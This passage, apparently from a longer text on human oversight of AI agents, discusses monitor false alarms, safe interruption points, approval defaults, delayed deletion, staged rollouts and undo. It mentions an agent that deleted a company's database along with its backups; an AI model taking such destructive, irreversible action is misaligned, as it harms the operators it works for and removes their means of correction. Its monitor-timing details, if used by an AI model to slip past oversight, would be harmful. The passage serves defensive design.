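**Unnecessary pauses delay work.** The detector in the earlier example raised 95 false alarms in 1,000 runs. If each one paused an agent for 12 minutes, eight in the queue and four while the operator investigated, the agents would lose 19 hours. The operator would have spent 6.3 hours on those alerts even without the pauses, so the pauses add only idle time for software. Companies can reduce this idle time by suspending only the risky permission. An agent that loses access to production can often keep working on the test copy.

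Some agents do harm if they pause even briefly, such as those that keep a web shop running or watch for fires. When such an agent pauses, a simpler program should take over the essential part of its work.

**Stopping midway can do harm.** The earlier half-finished database move is one example, and a car that stops in a motorway lane may cause a collision. Users' interruptions can do damage too. In the 50 least successful sessions in *SWE-chat*, one of the most common failures was the user ending the session before the agent had produced anything useful. Developers can divide long operations into steps that either finish completely or change nothing, and have the agent pause only between steps. However, if a step takes 40 seconds, the agent may keep working for 40 seconds after being told to stop, so the monitor has to warn at least that much earlier.

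When an operation can't be stopped safely partway through, the check should come before it starts. For example, if a car has to leave a tunnel before it can stop safely, the check should come before it enters the tunnel.

**An unanswered request needs a default.** If the engineer doesn't reply, the agent can wait, cancel the action or go ahead after a set time. If it goes ahead by default, the engineer has to interrupt the action before a deadline instead of approving it, as in the drone experiment, where the weapons software fired unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

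The choice depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an action would cause $50,000 of damage, and waiting until morning would cost $200. Going ahead has an expected cost of $500, so the agent should wait. If the possible damage were $10,000, the expected cost would be $100, and the agent should go ahead. The 1% estimate will often be a guess, which is a reason to wait when the damage could be large and permanent. A second person on call reduces the number of requests that reach the default.

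### Delay, staging and undo

Making actions easier to undo also gives people more time to intervene. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer drafts, dry runs, recycle bins and staged execution where possible. A dry run lists what a command would change without changing it.

A delay adds directly to the lead time. In the database episode, the company could hold every delete command for a fixed period before carrying it out.

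| Delay before deletion | Lead time | Responses that come too late |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 min | 64% |
| 10 min | 13 min | 7% |
| 30 min | 33 min | 0.4% |

A ten-minute delay would provide most of the benefit and cause very little inconvenience, because few people need a table deleted immediately. If the mail system in the earlier example had held each message for ten minutes, none of the 50 misdirected emails would have gone out. A delay is less suitable for a stock trade or a reply to a waiting customer.

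With staging, the agent makes a change for a small group first. Suppose an agent sets new prices for 100,000 customers, starting with 1,000 for an hour. If a mistake becomes visible after 20 minutes and the operator needs another 15 to stop the change, it affects only the first 1,000 customers. If the mistake took three hours to appear, the agent might already have changed the price for everyone. Each stage therefore has to last at least as long as a mistake takes to appear plus the time the operator needs to stop the change. Staging gives little protection against errors that take weeks to appear.

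Undo gives a person the most time to intervene. An agent that moves a file to a recycle bin instead of erasing it may give its user 30 days to restore it. Auto mode likewise leaves project edits unreviewed because version control can reverse them. But restoring a file doesn't reverse all the effects of the edit. If an edited settings file opens a server to the public, restoring the file an hour later won't take back data that strangers have already copied.

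The agent must also be unable to destroy whatever is needed to undo its work. PocketOS lost its backups along with its database. Backups give an operator more time only if the agent's credentials can't reach them and somebody has tested that they can be restored. The 30-hour outage at PocketOS also shows that damage can continue while people repair the data.

A company can restore a deleted table and perhaps recover a mistaken payment, but it can't undo the harm when an agent publishes private information, because it can't make people forget what they read. A circuit breaker that trips only after repeated signs of trouble may act too late to prevent this harm. An approval gate could prevent it if the person reads the request. Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, so that nobody has to notice and stop a dangerous action in time.
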